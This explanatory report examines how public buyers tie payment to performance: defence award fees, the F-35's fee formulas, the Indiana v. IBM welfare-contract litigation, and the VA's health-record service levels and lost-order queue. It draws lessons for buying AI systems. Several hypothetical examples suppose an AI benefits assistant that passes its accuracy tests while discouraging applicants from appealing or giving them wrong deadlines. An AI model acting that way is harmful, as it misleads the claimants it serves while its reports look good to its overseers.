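| Programme | Cost growth | Delay | Award fee paid to lead contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (cancelled in 2004) | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $203 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $849 million | 91% |
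| Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35 | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | More than 12 months | $160 million | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter's share came out at 100 percent even though its contractors had not earned the full fee in every period. The programme had put all the unearned fee into a reserve for later use, and GAO left such money out of the "available" total for as long as a contractor could still earn it. The department objected that it had no obligation to pay out the reserve.

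Buyers often scored contractors on conduct rather than results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management criteria such as the contractor's responsiveness to its customers and the quality of its contract proposals. A contractor can do well on these while the ship falls behind schedule, so a buyer's judgement can also fail to track results if the buyer judges the wrong things.

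The table is weaker evidence against the contractors than it looks. GAO acknowledged that much of the cost growth came from the department's own practices, such as unrealistic estimates, reliance on immature technology and unstable requirements, and a contractor can do good work on a badly planned programme. The study also had no comparison group of similar contracts without award fees, so it cannot show what the fees achieved. The department couldn't show this either, because it did not track how much it paid in fees. It is hard to believe that scores were high everywhere because the threat of losing money worked, given these programmes' records, and GAO found few signs that contractors faced much of a threat.

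Incentive fees set by formula did not produce better results. Contractors had overrun the target price, or expected to, on 52 percent of the 27 contracts with only incentive fees. But the fee on those contracts usually fell without an official having to decide to cut it.

Officials did withhold the money on one programme after they tied it to a single event. The contractor on the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted missile defence weapon, had received 95 percent of its award fee despite repeated delays and cost increases. In June 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the plan to reward a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of the $73.6 million fee. However, in May 2004 the department had raised the contract's cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and extended it by more than three years, so the contractor still gained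 a great deal of reimbursed work.

### Reform and its limits

The department responded in March 2006 by issuing guidance that limited rollover to exceptional circumstances and by telling officials to link fees to results. In April 2007, after Congress had required more detailed rules, the department set a scale under which unsatisfactory work would earn nothing, work that met only the basic requirements would earn at most 50 percent, and only outstanding work would earn 90 percent or more. The White House budget office sent similar guidance to all agencies that December, and in October 2008 Congress ordered the FAR amended to cover agencies outside defence. The resulting rule, issued in late 2009, prohibited rollover outright.

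GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) covers 645 evaluation periods on 100 contracts at five agencies. Rollover of unearned fees had fallen to 4 percent of the defence programmes in the sample, and GAO estimated that this would save more than $450 million on eight programmes by October 2010. On one Air Force satellite contract, the official who set the fee awarded none of the $10 million available for a period of unsatisfactory work. The contractor asked in writing to have the money added to the next period, and the programme refused.

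The generosity of the scores changed less. The department's 2007 data showed a median payment of 93 percent of the available fee, though much of this came from contracts that predated the new scale. An Air Force contracting official told the auditors that a contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated merely "good", which paid more than 85 percent. A Missile Defense Agency contract signed in December 2007, after the reform, still offered up to 84 percent for satisfactory work, defined as meeting *most* requirements. At the Department of Energy's Office of Science, a contractor could earn up to 84 percent for work that did not meet expectations.

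Scores fell where officials had less room for judgement. The Joint Strike Fighter programme introduced formulas for scoring software performance, combat capability and cost control, and these formulas governed about 30 percent of its award pool. The contractor consistently scored lower in those areas than it had under the earlier, vaguer criteria, and the programme saved almost $29 million in under two years.

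### The F-35's formulas

The recent F-35 fees are mostly incentive fees with numerical targets, so the programme is also a test of whether formulas solve the problem. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), all 110 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before.

For aircraft in production lots 13 and 14, delivered between 2021 and 2024, Lockheed could earn part of an on-time delivery fee even if an aircraft arrived up to 60 days late. It earned a large percentage of that fee, though the exact amounts are confidential. For lot 15, officials expected the formula to deny Lockheed the vast majority of its fee, because a software and hardware upgrade had fallen far behind. The programme then modified the contract to redirect more than $100 million of unearned fee to pay Lockheed for software laboratory capacity,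 and more than $100 million for repairs, upgrade hardware and test equipment. This was a formula fee, not an award fee, but GAO called the change a second chance to earn the money. The spending may have been useful, since the programme believed that problems in these areas were causing the delays. But a contractor that expects such a change has less reason to fear missing the target.

Pratt & Whitney's case is a more ordinary one of badly weighted incentives. In 2024 the company delivered all 123 of its engines late, yet it earned between 37 and 78 percent of the available fee on lots 14 to 16. The rewards for quality tests and short assembly times outweighed the penalties for lateness, which came to just over $10 million.

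Sustainment, which covers maintenance, repairs and spare parts, has a similar record. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, and the share of time that they could fly all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Lockheed is not responsible for all of the decline. The military services had spent too little on spare parts, and Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 drop to new aircraft that the government had accepted before their software was ready for combat.

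From 2020 to 2023, the programme paid Lockheed about $114 million of the $269 million available in fees for readiness and parts supply. The contracts set the minimum readiness for a fee well below what the services required. Officials and Lockheed met each quarter to "reconcile" the measured rate by removing the effect of problems outside Lockheed's control. In a hypothetical case, if aircraft were fully capable 36 percent of the time and the two sides agreed that military maintenance delays had lowered the rate by four points, the programme would calculate the fee from 40 percent.

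These adjustments moved the readiness rate into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 performance periods. Without them, GAO estimated, the readiness fee would have been about $30 million instead of $55 million, and the supply fee about $30 million instead of $59 million. The auditors judged that the adjustments appeared to follow the contract. It is reasonable not to penalize a contractor for delays the customer caused, much as the Department of Labor adjusted job training targets for the local economy. But every exclusion made the measure reflect less closely what the services wanted, which was aircraft able to fly.

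The 2024 contract dropped readiness and paid a fee for one supply measure, with a target of 77 percent when the previous quarter's figure was already 76. Programme officials said the fee, just over $3 million, was partly a way to keep Lockheed engaged in negotiating the next contract. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found in December 2025 that the department had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion without a reduction, although aircraft were available only half the time in fiscal 2024.

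The current contract, for 2025 to 2028, also ties fees to supply measures, including the share of aircraft that cannot fly all their missions because they lack spare parts. Lockheed can earn fees when that share is between 24 and 38 percent, although the programme's goal is 15 percent. Officials defend the change by pointing out, fairly, that Lockheed has more control over parts than over readiness. But Lockheed also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and now has no fee at stake for doing it well.

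### What would make discretion credible

The case for discretion is that a supervisor who watches all of a caseworker's work can reward the parts that a placement bonus neglects. Likewise, an agency could reward an AI supplier for promptly reporting a fault the agency had not foreseen. In GAO's 2005 survey, defence officials who used award and incentive fees credited them with better performance on an estimated 77 percent of contracts. On award-fee contracts, they also pointed to quicker attention from the contractor's managers.

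The department also argued that satisfactory work deserves some of the award fee. This argument is stronger than GAO allowed, because about 60 percent of cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee, so the award fee was often the contractor's only profit. Part of the 90 percent was therefore ordinary profit that the contractor would have earned anyway under another type of contract. GAO replied that the department could pay a base fee for acceptable work and keep the award fee for excellence. Gill (2011), in *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, read the audit as a condemnation of the fee-determining officials and asked why the department had not defended them.

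The main difficulty is that officials bear the consequences of giving a low score. On major weapons programmes, board members generally come from the programme office, which needs the contractor's continued cooperation and may look bad if the contractor does. A low score also invites an appeal, while a generous one does the official no personal harm. Earlier research that GAO reviewed found that many board members started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct, instead of starting from zero. GAO did not test why scores were so high, so it is partly an inference that dependence on the supplier raised them. But F-35 officials did say that Lockheed has a lot of leverage in negotiations, and no other company could quickly take over the aircraft.

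Written reasons would help if they tied each score to specific events and the official published them or sent them to someone who would check them. Records can be poor even when a formula sets the fee. The F-35 office calculated fees with a different formula from the one in the contract, did not document the change, and gave GAO three versions of the spreadsheet.

The evaluator should also be independent of the programme. It is not enough for a senior outsider to sign the decision if the programme office writes the file. For an AI service, the evaluator would need its own access to logs and its own tests. Otherwise it would be relying on the supplier's account of its own performance.

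A contractor should not get a second chance to earn a fee it has missed, a practice known as rollover. The next period's fee already gives the buyer the leverage that defence officials hoped to keep through rollover after a bad period. Rollover also ties up public money. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* notes that Congress once cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million because of fees that the programme had carried forward. NASA's rule for hardware is a better model. It treats interim fees as provisional and lets the agency take them back if, for example, the finished satellite fails to launch. An AI buyer could likewise reclaim fees for faults that appear only after months of use, as long as the contract sets in advance how far back those claims can go.

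## Indiana v. IBM: what courts did with missed service levels

Defence officials seldom withheld the fees they controlled, but Indiana ended its contract with IBM, which was processing the state's welfare applications. The State gave notice for cause in October 2009, less than three years into the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract. Both sides sued, and the litigation lasted until October 2019. The contract set numerical performance standards and the sums IBM had to pay for missing them. IBM had missed some of the standards and paid the sums, and three courts in turn had to decide whether the State could still end the contract over those misses. The case did not involve AI and the rulings bind only Indiana's courts, so everything below about AI suppliers is inferred from the judges' reasoning.

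### The contract and its measures

Governor Mitch Daniels had called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. He wanted people to apply for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) online or through a call centre, without having to meet a caseworker. Central staff would process applications for the whole state. IBM signed the contract on December 27, 2006, and led a group of subcontractors, the largest of which was ACS. The contract ran to more than 160 pages, with 44 attachments. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors, but the State kept control of policy and of the final decision on each application.

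*State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016) lists eight standards by which the contract measured satisfactory performance. Under the first six, IBM had to comply with every term, follow the agreed work plans and milestones, meet the performance standards in an attached schedule, pass audits, attend meetings, and file accurate reports on time. The seventh was the State's determination that the work was satisfactory, and the eighth was IBM's efforts to help the State achieve its policy objectives.

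Four categories of measure carried money consequences.

| Category | What it covered | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels | Accuracy in processing applications | Only from "Steady State", when all 92 counties would be on the new system |
| Key performance indicators | Other things that mattered to the State and applicants, such as timely processing | Originally from Steady State; the parties moved eleven of the twenty forward to September 2008 |
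| Critical transition milestones | Dates in the move to the new system | During the rollout |
| Federal penalties | Half of any federal fine for missing certain food-stamp and work-participation targets | From Steady State, by IBM's account |

The project never reached Steady State, so the accuracy service levels never took effect. The charges for missed indicators were also small. In the Court of Appeals ruling, *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Chief Judge Vaidik (2014) puts liquidated damages at $150,000 to $350,000 for a missed milestone but only $500 to $5,000 for a missed indicator. The contract's price averaged about $10.8 million a month, so a $5,000 charge was about 0.05 percent of a month's fee. In the invented enquiry-line contract, missing a threshold by one point cost 2 percent.

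A separate clause listed the State's policy objectives, starting with "efficient, accurate and timely eligibility determinations". The parties had to read any ambiguous term in line with these objectives, but the objectives could not "change or expand" IBM's obligations unless both sides agreed to a formal change.

The State could end the contract whenever it judged that to be in its best interest, but it would owe IBM close-out payments. If it ended the contract for cause, it could claim the cost of replacing IBM. Cause meant a breach that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole", or a series of smaller breaches that together amounted to one. The parties therefore spent much of the next decade arguing about whether IBM's breach was material.

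### From rollout to termination

Call handling was poor from the start. In June 2007, before any county had moved to the new system, the head of the state welfare agency, Mitch Roob, complained to IBM about tens of thousands of unanswered calls. The State still approved a pilot in twelve counties that October and 47 more counties by May 2008, bringing the total to 59 of Indiana's 92 counties.

By then the country was in recession. Applications for benefits rose 21 percent from the previous year, and Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled over two years. In 2008 floods and other disasters hit most of the state, and officials moved about a third of the project's workforce to emergency claims. The two sides agreed in September 2008 to suspend the rollout. Over the life of the project the State expanded IBM's work eleven times, which added $178 million to the price. One expansion covered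 a new health insurance plan for people on low incomes, which drew far more applications than the State had forecast.

Officials praised the project anyway. Roob told the legislature in May 2008 that the State was serving more people, and faster, than ever. In October an agency director gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. In December Daniels conceded that the new system was "far from perfect" but called it far better than the old one.

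In March 2009 Roob's successor, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, misfiled documents, high staff turnover and late decisions. IBM replied that 21 of them matched no measure in the contract and that six matched standards not yet in force, which left nine. IBM still agreed in July to a corrective plan with 22 quick fixes and 31 longer-term ones. Later that month the federal agency that oversees Medicaid found that Indiana was consistently breaking the rules on processing applications. In September Murphy said IBM had improved its technology and added staff, but that decisions were no more timely.

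That same month the State chose a different design, later called Hybrid, which moved decisions back to local offices and gave applicants more contact with staff. It asked IBM to run the new system, but the two could not agree on a price. On October 15 the State gave notice of termination, having paid IBM about $437 million. Daniels told reporters that IBM had tried hard and that the cause was "a flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice", a remark IBM's lawyers used to support their case.

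### Who decides what counts as a material breach

Judge David Dreyer heard the case for six weeks without a jury. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote in his July 2012 ruling, quoted by Governing. But he found that the State had failed to prove a material breach, and he awarded IBM about $62.7 million, including interest, and the State nothing.

Dreyer used a balancing test. He weighed the State's estimate that IBM had processed as many as 80,000 of a million applications late over twelve months against the 19 of 24 key performance indicators that IBM consistently met. He also considered the State's gains, which were less fraud, more welfare recipients in work, and an electronic system that Hybrid still relied on. He drew on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow. Its tests of whether a breach is material include how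 much of the expected benefit the injured party has lost and how likely the other party is to correct its failure. According to commentary on Mondaq, he thought it "premature and problematic" to judge IBM's performance so early.

Counting the indicators is the weakest part of this reasoning. The 19 indicators that IBM met included document scanning, performance reporting and system availability. The State's complaint was mainly about late decisions, and someone waiting for food stamps gains little from a promptly scanned form if the decision comes late.

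In February 2014 the Court of Appeals reversed Dreyer by two votes to one. Vaidik asked whether IBM's failures went to the heart of the contract, which she found in the policy objectives of providing timely and reliable service to poor people within federal rules. IBM had failed at that, so the other benefits could not prevent a finding of material breach. Judge Friedlander dissented because he thought that the words "as a whole" called for the kind of weighing Dreyer had done, and that the majority's test was so strict that IBM could never have avoided a material breach. He exaggerated the test's strictness, since Vaidik relied on persistent lateness and not on a single late case, but she did not say how much lateness would be too much.

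The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in March 2016, with four justices agreeing and one not taking part. Justice David held that when a contract sets its own standard for material breach, that standard governs, and judges use the Restatement only when the contract has none. He agreed with Friedlander on this point but still found for the State. He reasoned that the standard concerned IBM's performance, so neither the benefits to the State nor the $437 million IBM had received counted. He concluded that IBM's repeated failures were material together, though no single breach was serious enough by itself.

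Indiana's contract barely defined material breach, since it called a breach material if it was material considering the whole agreement. David gave the phrase some content by comparing IBM's record with the eight standards, but he did not say how many failures it would take or how bad they would have to be. The next contractor with the same clause therefore cannot tell when its own failures would amount to a material breach.

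The buyer of an AI system could fill that gap in advance by specifying, for example, that accuracy below the agreed level in any three months out of twelve is a material breach. An Indiana court would presumably enforce the term as written. If the contract keeps the vague phrase, the supplier can't defend a failure by pointing to improvements elsewhere, though it probably expects to. Suppose a model update makes a benefits assistant faster and better at five tasks, but worse at telling applicants about their appeal deadlines. Dreyer would have counted the improvements in the supplier's favour when deciding whether the breach was material, but David would not have.

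The clause on a series of breaches also suits AI systems, whose failures may be many but individually minor. Indiana's version required the State to give notice within three months of the last breach it relied on. A buyer of an AI system with a similar clause would need to keep dated logs of each failure and review them often enough to give notice in time.

### Whether paying for a failure excuses it

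Nobody disputed that IBM had paid the liquidated damages for its late processing. Dreyer concluded that payment was an alternative way of performing the contract, so the missed measures were not a breach. A witness from First Data, the firm that checked IBM's compliance for the State, testified that if IBM missed the timeliness measure in a month and paid, it was "technically not a contractual breach". One of the State's own people said much the same. Dreyer also reasoned that the parties gave timeliness little weight, because they had attached the same tiny sum to it as to the other indicators.

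However, the size of the sums is poor evidence of how much a service level mattered. The contract described them as estimates of the State's financial loss, but when a family gets its food stamps three weeks late, the family bears most of the loss.

Both higher courts rejected Dreyer's conclusion because of the contract's wording. Liquidated damages were the "sole and exclusive remedy" for certain losses, but the same provision preserved the State's right to terminate. The State could therefore collect only the fixed sum for a month with missed service levels, but it could still count that month toward a case for ending the contract. Friedlander read Dreyer more generously, as accepting that the misses were breaches but finding them immaterial because the State had been compensated.

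Under Dreyer's reading, IBM could have missed one indicator by any margin for a whole year and paid only $60,000, assuming a monthly charge at the top rate of $5,000. That would have been an odd result, because Indiana's contract did not give IBM the option to pay instead of perform. Some contracts deliberately give suppliers that option, and a buyer may be content with it when the failure costs the buyer only money.

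An AI buyer with service credits for missed accuracy or uptime therefore needs a sentence that preserves its right to terminate. If the contract calls credits the sole remedy without such a sentence, the supplier could make Dreyer's argument with stronger support from the text. With the sentence, each credit paid is a dated record of a failure that the buyer can later use to show a series of breaches. The buyer's contract managers should also avoid telling the supplier that paying the credit settles the matter. Indiana's contract was clear enough to override such remarks, but a judge might give them weight where the text is ambiguous.

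### Policy objectives and the State's satisfaction

IBM objected that Vaidik had ignored the clause under which the policy objectives could not enlarge IBM's duties. David accepted that the objectives imposed no obligations by themselves and that the Court of Appeals might have put too much weight on them. But the eighth performance standard covered IBM's efforts to help the State achieve those objectives. David found that IBM had fallen short of this standard because its conduct had contributed to Indiana's failures to decide applications on time and to obey federal law.

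This reasoning is a little too quick, because the standard referred to efforts and David inferred a lack of effort from bad results. Another part of the contract required "commercially reasonable efforts" to support the objectives, defined roughly as what a determined and well-managed organisation would do. Such an organisation can still fail, especially with a flawed design, and Daniels himself had said that effort was not the problem.

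Buyers of AI often want a contract to say that a system must be fair, safe and helpful. If those words appear only in a statement of purpose with Indiana's disclaimer attached, they would help a judge interpret other terms but would not create a duty. If the contract also measures the supplier's efforts toward those purposes, the purposes would count when the judge considers whether there has been a material breach. A supplier would be wise to ask for a definition of those efforts, such as running a named set of bias tests every month and correcting any fault within 30 days. The definition would also let the buyer verify whether the supplier had run the tests.

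The seventh standard was the State's own determination, but the courts gave the State less discretion than defence officials have over award fees. When a contract concerns commercial quality or fitness for use, which informed outsiders can judge, the test under Indiana law is whether a reasonable person in the same position would be satisfied. The State therefore could not win merely by declaring itself dissatisfied.

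IBM's own people supported the State's case. Brian Whitfield, an IBM vice president at the time of signing, testified that the project had not performed at a level he would have found satisfactory and that the State had a reasonable basis for its view. The company's on-site project executive also acknowledged problems in 2009, and IBM's representative at the trial conceded that he had heard no witness call the 2009 performance good. David gave little weight to officials' earlier praise because it came before 2009 and mostly compared the new system with the old one. He also gave little weight to the expansions of IBM's work, since the State would naturally give more welfare work to the company already doing it.

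Dreyer had mentioned the dissatisfaction but treated satisfaction as only one of eight standards. David agreed that dissatisfaction might not be enough alone, but held that it counted along with the other failures. He then listed problems from Murphy's letter as further evidence of poor performance, without discussing IBM's objection that 21 of the 36 matched no contractual measure. This may be the most useful part of the case for buyers who cannot fully specify a system's behaviour, because the satisfaction standard, and to some extent the one on policy objectives, let the State rely on problems it had never written a measure for.

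Suppose an AI assistant passes its accuracy tests but often discourages people from appealing. No measure covers this, but under a clause like Indiana's, an agency could argue that no reasonable buyer would be satisfied. It would still have to prove the pattern with transcripts or complaints. The supplier's internal test reports and its engineers' messages might help the agency's case, as IBM's executives helped Indiana's. An agency that had publicly praised the assistant for a year would have a weaker case, particularly if the praise was recent.

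### Recession, floods and the change procedure

The contract had procedures for both a recession and floods. It listed the assumptions behind the price, including that Indiana would have no "material economic downturn". If an assumption proved wrong, IBM could request a change in terms, but only through the contract's change order process. If floods or other events outside its control kept it from performing, IBM had to notify the State. IBM neither requested a change to account for the recession nor notified the State about the floods.

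Before the trial, Dreyer ruled that neither event could excuse IBM, but he cited both in his final decision. IBM argued that he had used them only to judge how serious its failures were, which the Restatement allowed. Vaidik thought this difference did not matter, and David held that the contract's own procedures did not allow for it. The surge in health plan applications did not excuse IBM's lateness either, because the state had already paid IBM for that work under a change order. Excusing the lateness as well would have compensated IBM twice.

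The result on the floods seems harsh. The State knew about them, had reassigned the staff itself, and had signed the order suspending the rollout, so it would have learned very little from a formal notice. The rule makes more sense for the recession. A timely request would have made the parties negotiate a new price or new targets while they could still measure the extra work. IBM knew how to make such a request, since it had obtained change orders for other work. It may have held back because asking for relief would have meant admitting that it expected to miss its targets, though the judges did not find this.

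IBM also blamed the State for designing a system with so little personal contact. Vaidik answered that IBM presumably would not have signed if it had thought the concept unworkable, and David quoted this with approval. Both considered the State's motives irrelevant. Even if Daniels had ended the contract because he had changed his mind about the design, the State could terminate it for cause if IBM was in material breach.

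AI systems often drift because the world changes. An AI contract could deal with such changes in the same way, by listing what the price and accuracy target assume, such as the monthly number of enquiries, the languages people use, the types of document they send and the benefit rules in force. Suppose the legislature rewrites the benefit rules in March and the assistant's accuracy falls from 95 to 88 percent in April. Under the Indiana courts' approach, a supplier that asked for a change in March could get extra time or money, while one that first mentioned the new rules when the agency complained in October would probably get neither.

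IBM could hardly have missed a recession, but an AI supplier may not see that the questions put to its model have changed, especially if the agency holds the logs. It therefore seems fair for the time limit for notice to run from when the supplier could reasonably have known. Given the ruling on design, a company that agrees to deploy a model without human review of benefit denials, because the agency wants to save money, will probably not be able to blame that decision later.

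### The damages, and who pays for them next time

The Supreme Court sent the case back to Dreyer to calculate damages. In May 2016 he awarded the State nothing, finding that it had not proved its losses with enough certainty. The State asked for a different judge that same day, and the Supreme Court ordered Dreyer to vacate his decision. Judge Heather Welch took over and reached these figures in August 2017.

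| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct damages to the State, at the contract's cap | $125,000,000 |
| Consequential damages to the State, at the contract's cap | $3,000,000 |
| Less fees for taking over IBM's subcontracts | −$40,000,000 |
| Less equipment the State kept | −$9,510,795 |
| Less two unpaid change orders | −$311,096 |
| Net payment from IBM | $78,178,109 |

Direct damages cover losses that follow immediately from the breach, here the cost of replacing IBM, while consequential damages cover knock-on losses. Most of the direct damages came from the subcontractors, who cost the State over $103 million more under Hybrid. Another $22.5 million went on items such as software maintenance, overtime and office leases.

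IBM kept its $49.5 million in subcontract and equipment fees even though it had breached the contract. The State took over seven subcontracts at prices fixed in the contract, $10 million for ACS's and $5 million for each of the others, for a total of $40 million. The State needed them for only about a month, to continue providing benefits while it negotiated new ones. The courts treated the $40 million as the price of a right that the State had chosen to use, so IBM's breach did not cancel the fees.

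In 2018 the Indiana Court of Appeals refused the State a further $36.5 million for the salaries of new staff. It also refused to raise the cap on direct damages, which was the larger of $125 million and the fees paid in the twelve months before the most recent claim. The State had paid IBM at least $158 million in the year before termination, but the court dated the claim from the lawsuit, filed seven months after the termination notice, by which time the yearly total had dropped below $125 million. The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic* reports that the State originally wanted more than $437 million, the whole amount it had paid. It recovered about 18 percent of that, before interest.

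Justice David's opinion in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) left the award in place and addressed only the date from which IBM could collect interest on its fees. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Amended Order* (2019) moved that date to March 14, 2018, and ended the dispute, which had lasted as long as the contract's planned term.

Justice Slaughter dissented from the damages award. He thought the State had bought one system from IBM and then charged IBM for a different, more expensive one. The State had asked IBM to build Hybrid through a change order, and parties do not negotiate changes to a contract that already requires the work. He would have applied the $3 million cap to the extra cost of Hybrid. If the cap had applied to all the State's replacement costs, the State would have ended up owing IBM about $47 million.

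The Court of Appeals answered that IBM's original proposal had promised that applicants could still see someone in person, that the contract called for a help centre in each county, and that nothing in the relevant schedule required a central call centre. The contract also let the State recover the cost of services "similar" to those it had lost, not only identical ones. Still, Slaughter's argument about change orders is stronger. Daniels had publicly called the switch a major correction, and asking for a new design is different from asking for the old one to work.

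Slaughter also warned that suppliers would respond by refusing to deal with Indiana or by adding a risk premium to their bids. He offered no evidence and did not claim to know how large the premium would be, but the prediction is plausible, especially for AI suppliers, who often cannot foresee their systems' failures. They would want to know what could count as replacing a failed system. If a model that screens benefit claims fails and the agency hires 200 people to do the work, Indiana's courts might well treat their pay as a direct loss or, as with the new state employees, refuse it as a windfall. The contract could define replacement as the same tasks at the same volume for up to twelve months, whether done by staff or another model, and could set the cap with the cost of that work in mind. The supplier could then account for that cost in its bid.

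## The veterans' health record system: service levels and short renewals

Indiana could end IBM's contract and keep paying benefits because it took over the subcontractors who did the work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) would find it much harder to drop the supplier of its electronic health record, the system in which clinicians read patients' histories and order tests and appointments. VA hired Cerner in May 2018 on a ten-year contract, and Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022. For the first five years, Cerner owed VA credits for missing only one service level, the share of time that the system was running. Cerner met it in most months, including seven in a row during a period when the system lost thousands of clinicians' orders. In 2023 VA added measures, raised the credits and replaced a five-year renewal with one-year terms.

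### What each service level counts

The contract's procedures sort serious faults by their effect on users. In an outage, the entire system is unusable. In a performance degradation, the system is up but something runs slowly. Incomplete functionality means that one or more functions no longer work as intended while the rest carry on. The definitions appear in the VA Office of Inspector General's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls* (2024), an audit by the department's internal watchdog. These are the main service levels for the system's reliability:

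| Measure | What it counts | Threshold | Credit for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage-free time (availability) | Share of the month without an outage | 99.9%; 99.95% from June 2023 | Since 2018 |
| Incident-free time | Share of the month without a slowdown or broken function, leaving outages aside | 93% from June 2023; 95% from September 2023 | Since 2023 |
| User interruptions | Freezes, hangs and crashes of more than five seconds, per user per day | Half of users average 5 or fewer; 90% average 10 or fewer; 99% average 50 or fewer | Since 2023 |
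| Ticket resolution | Share of fault reports that Oracle resolves or mitigates in time | Critical: all within 5 hours. High: 90% within 16 hours. Moderate and minor: 80% within 4 and 6 business days | Since September 2023 |

Availability is the percentage of a month's minutes without an outage. April 2023 had 43,200 minutes, so the 99.9 percent threshold allowed about 43 minutes of outage. Two faults that month reduced availability to 99.319 percent, according to Oracle's statement in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2024), the record of a hearing held in November 2023. That is about 294 minutes of outage, or nearly five hours.

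The biggest omission from this calculation is partial failure. The auditors counted 826 major incidents between October 2020 and March 2024, which affected the system for 1,909 hours. Only 27 involved an outage, and those lasted about 93 hours in all, so the availability figure left out about 95 percent of the affected time. On March 14, 2022, for example, a faulty update corrupted the credentials of 872 users at the VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, who could not open part of the record for ten hours. If nothing else had gone wrong that month, availability would still have been 100 percent. Even the incident-free measure that VA added later would have passed comfortably, at about 98.6 percent.

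Oracle's figure also leaves out scheduled maintenance and outages that were someone else's responsibility. That may be why Oracle told Congress it had achieved 100 percent availability in 12 of the last 13 months, while VA reported it in 10 of the last 12. Some exclusions are fair, since a Defense Department database caused many of the early slowdowns. But the auditors found that neither the contract nor the procedures specified who decides which party is responsible for an incident.

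At the hearing, Representative Matt Rosendale, who chaired it, objected that the figures cover 24 hours a day although most staff work in the daytime. Kurt DelBene, VA's chief information officer, answered that Spokane's hospital never closes and that every hour counts however many people are using the system. The choice of hours matters a great deal if outages cluster in the working day, but little if they occur at random. If all 294 minutes of April's outages had fallen within twenty ten-hour working days, staff on those shifts would have had the system about 97.5 percent of the time.

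The newer measures cover more faults, but their thresholds are generous. Under a 95 percent threshold, Oracle can leave a function slow or broken for 36 hours in a 30-day month without owing anything. When the parties agreed on the three interruption thresholds in May 2023, Oracle had already met them every month since January. In September 2023 the figure for the worst-served 1 percent of users was about 20 interruptions a day, well below the limit of 50. DelBene told the subcommittee that this was unacceptable.

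### The unknown queue

Spokane was the first VA hospital to switch to the new record, on October 24, 2020. To order an X-ray or a follow-up appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that nobody had matched to that kind of order in the software. If the clinician picked one of these, the order appeared to go through, but the system sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue without alerting the clinician or the clinic that should have received it.

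By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone to the unknown queue, 8,531 of them for radiology, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022). VA clinicians identified 149 adverse events in 1,286 assessments, rating two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up psychiatric appointment, later called a crisis line and was admitted to hospital. Healthcare IT News' *VA renews Oracle Cerner EHR modernization contract, with renegotiated terms* reports harm to at least 149 patients. This somewhat overstates the harm, because VA's minor category covers events with no injury and no extra care. One patient in that category, who had uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for an appointment.

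Cerner missed the availability target in November 2020 and then met it every month from December to June. The lost orders did not affect availability, because the screens loaded and the system accepted the orders. The later incident-free measure might also have missed the problem, because it counts functions that no longer work as intended, and the queue was an optional feature of every version of Cerner's product. The ticket measure starts only when someone reports a fault. A radiology technician did so four days after the launch, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. Cerner did not finish removing the unmatched locations until September 2021, and the system did not warn clinicians until February 2022.

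Comparing the number of orders signed with the number received each day would have exposed the loss within days. VA could have required this check, but someone would have had to foresee that the system could accept an order and then lose it. Buyers of AI will face many failures of this kind. For example, a benefits assistant that promptly gives claimants the wrong deadline would count as fully available under VA's original measure.

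Cerner had less excuse, because it knew about the queue. Customers had been reporting problems with it on the company's help forum since at least 2014. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information before the launch, and a Cerner vice president whom the company's general counsel had named as its expert knew of none. After the inspectors circulated a draft, the company produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. The document cited an email that VA's programme office could not produce. The leader and the leader's supervisor both told the inspectors they had not known about the queue before the launch.

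VA's deputy secretary nevertheless defended the company. He argued that VA and the company had developed the queue together and that orders went missing mainly through human error. He also said the radiology orders should not be counted, because staff had not left them unfilled. The inspectors replied that VA's old system alerts the clinician and refuses an invalid order, and that radiology staff still had to deal with every order in the queue. They did not independently verify VA's data, so their evidence is stronger on the design than on the exact number of injuries.

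Senior VA officials had known about harm to patients since late 2021, but in April 2022 the programme's executive director still told Congress that there was no evidence of any. In June the director told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked that morning and found 522. A term requiring the supplier to disclose faults reported by its other customers would have helped VA. It would not have fixed officials' reluctance to criticise a system they were responsible for, a problem that also affected defence award fees.

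### What a miss cost

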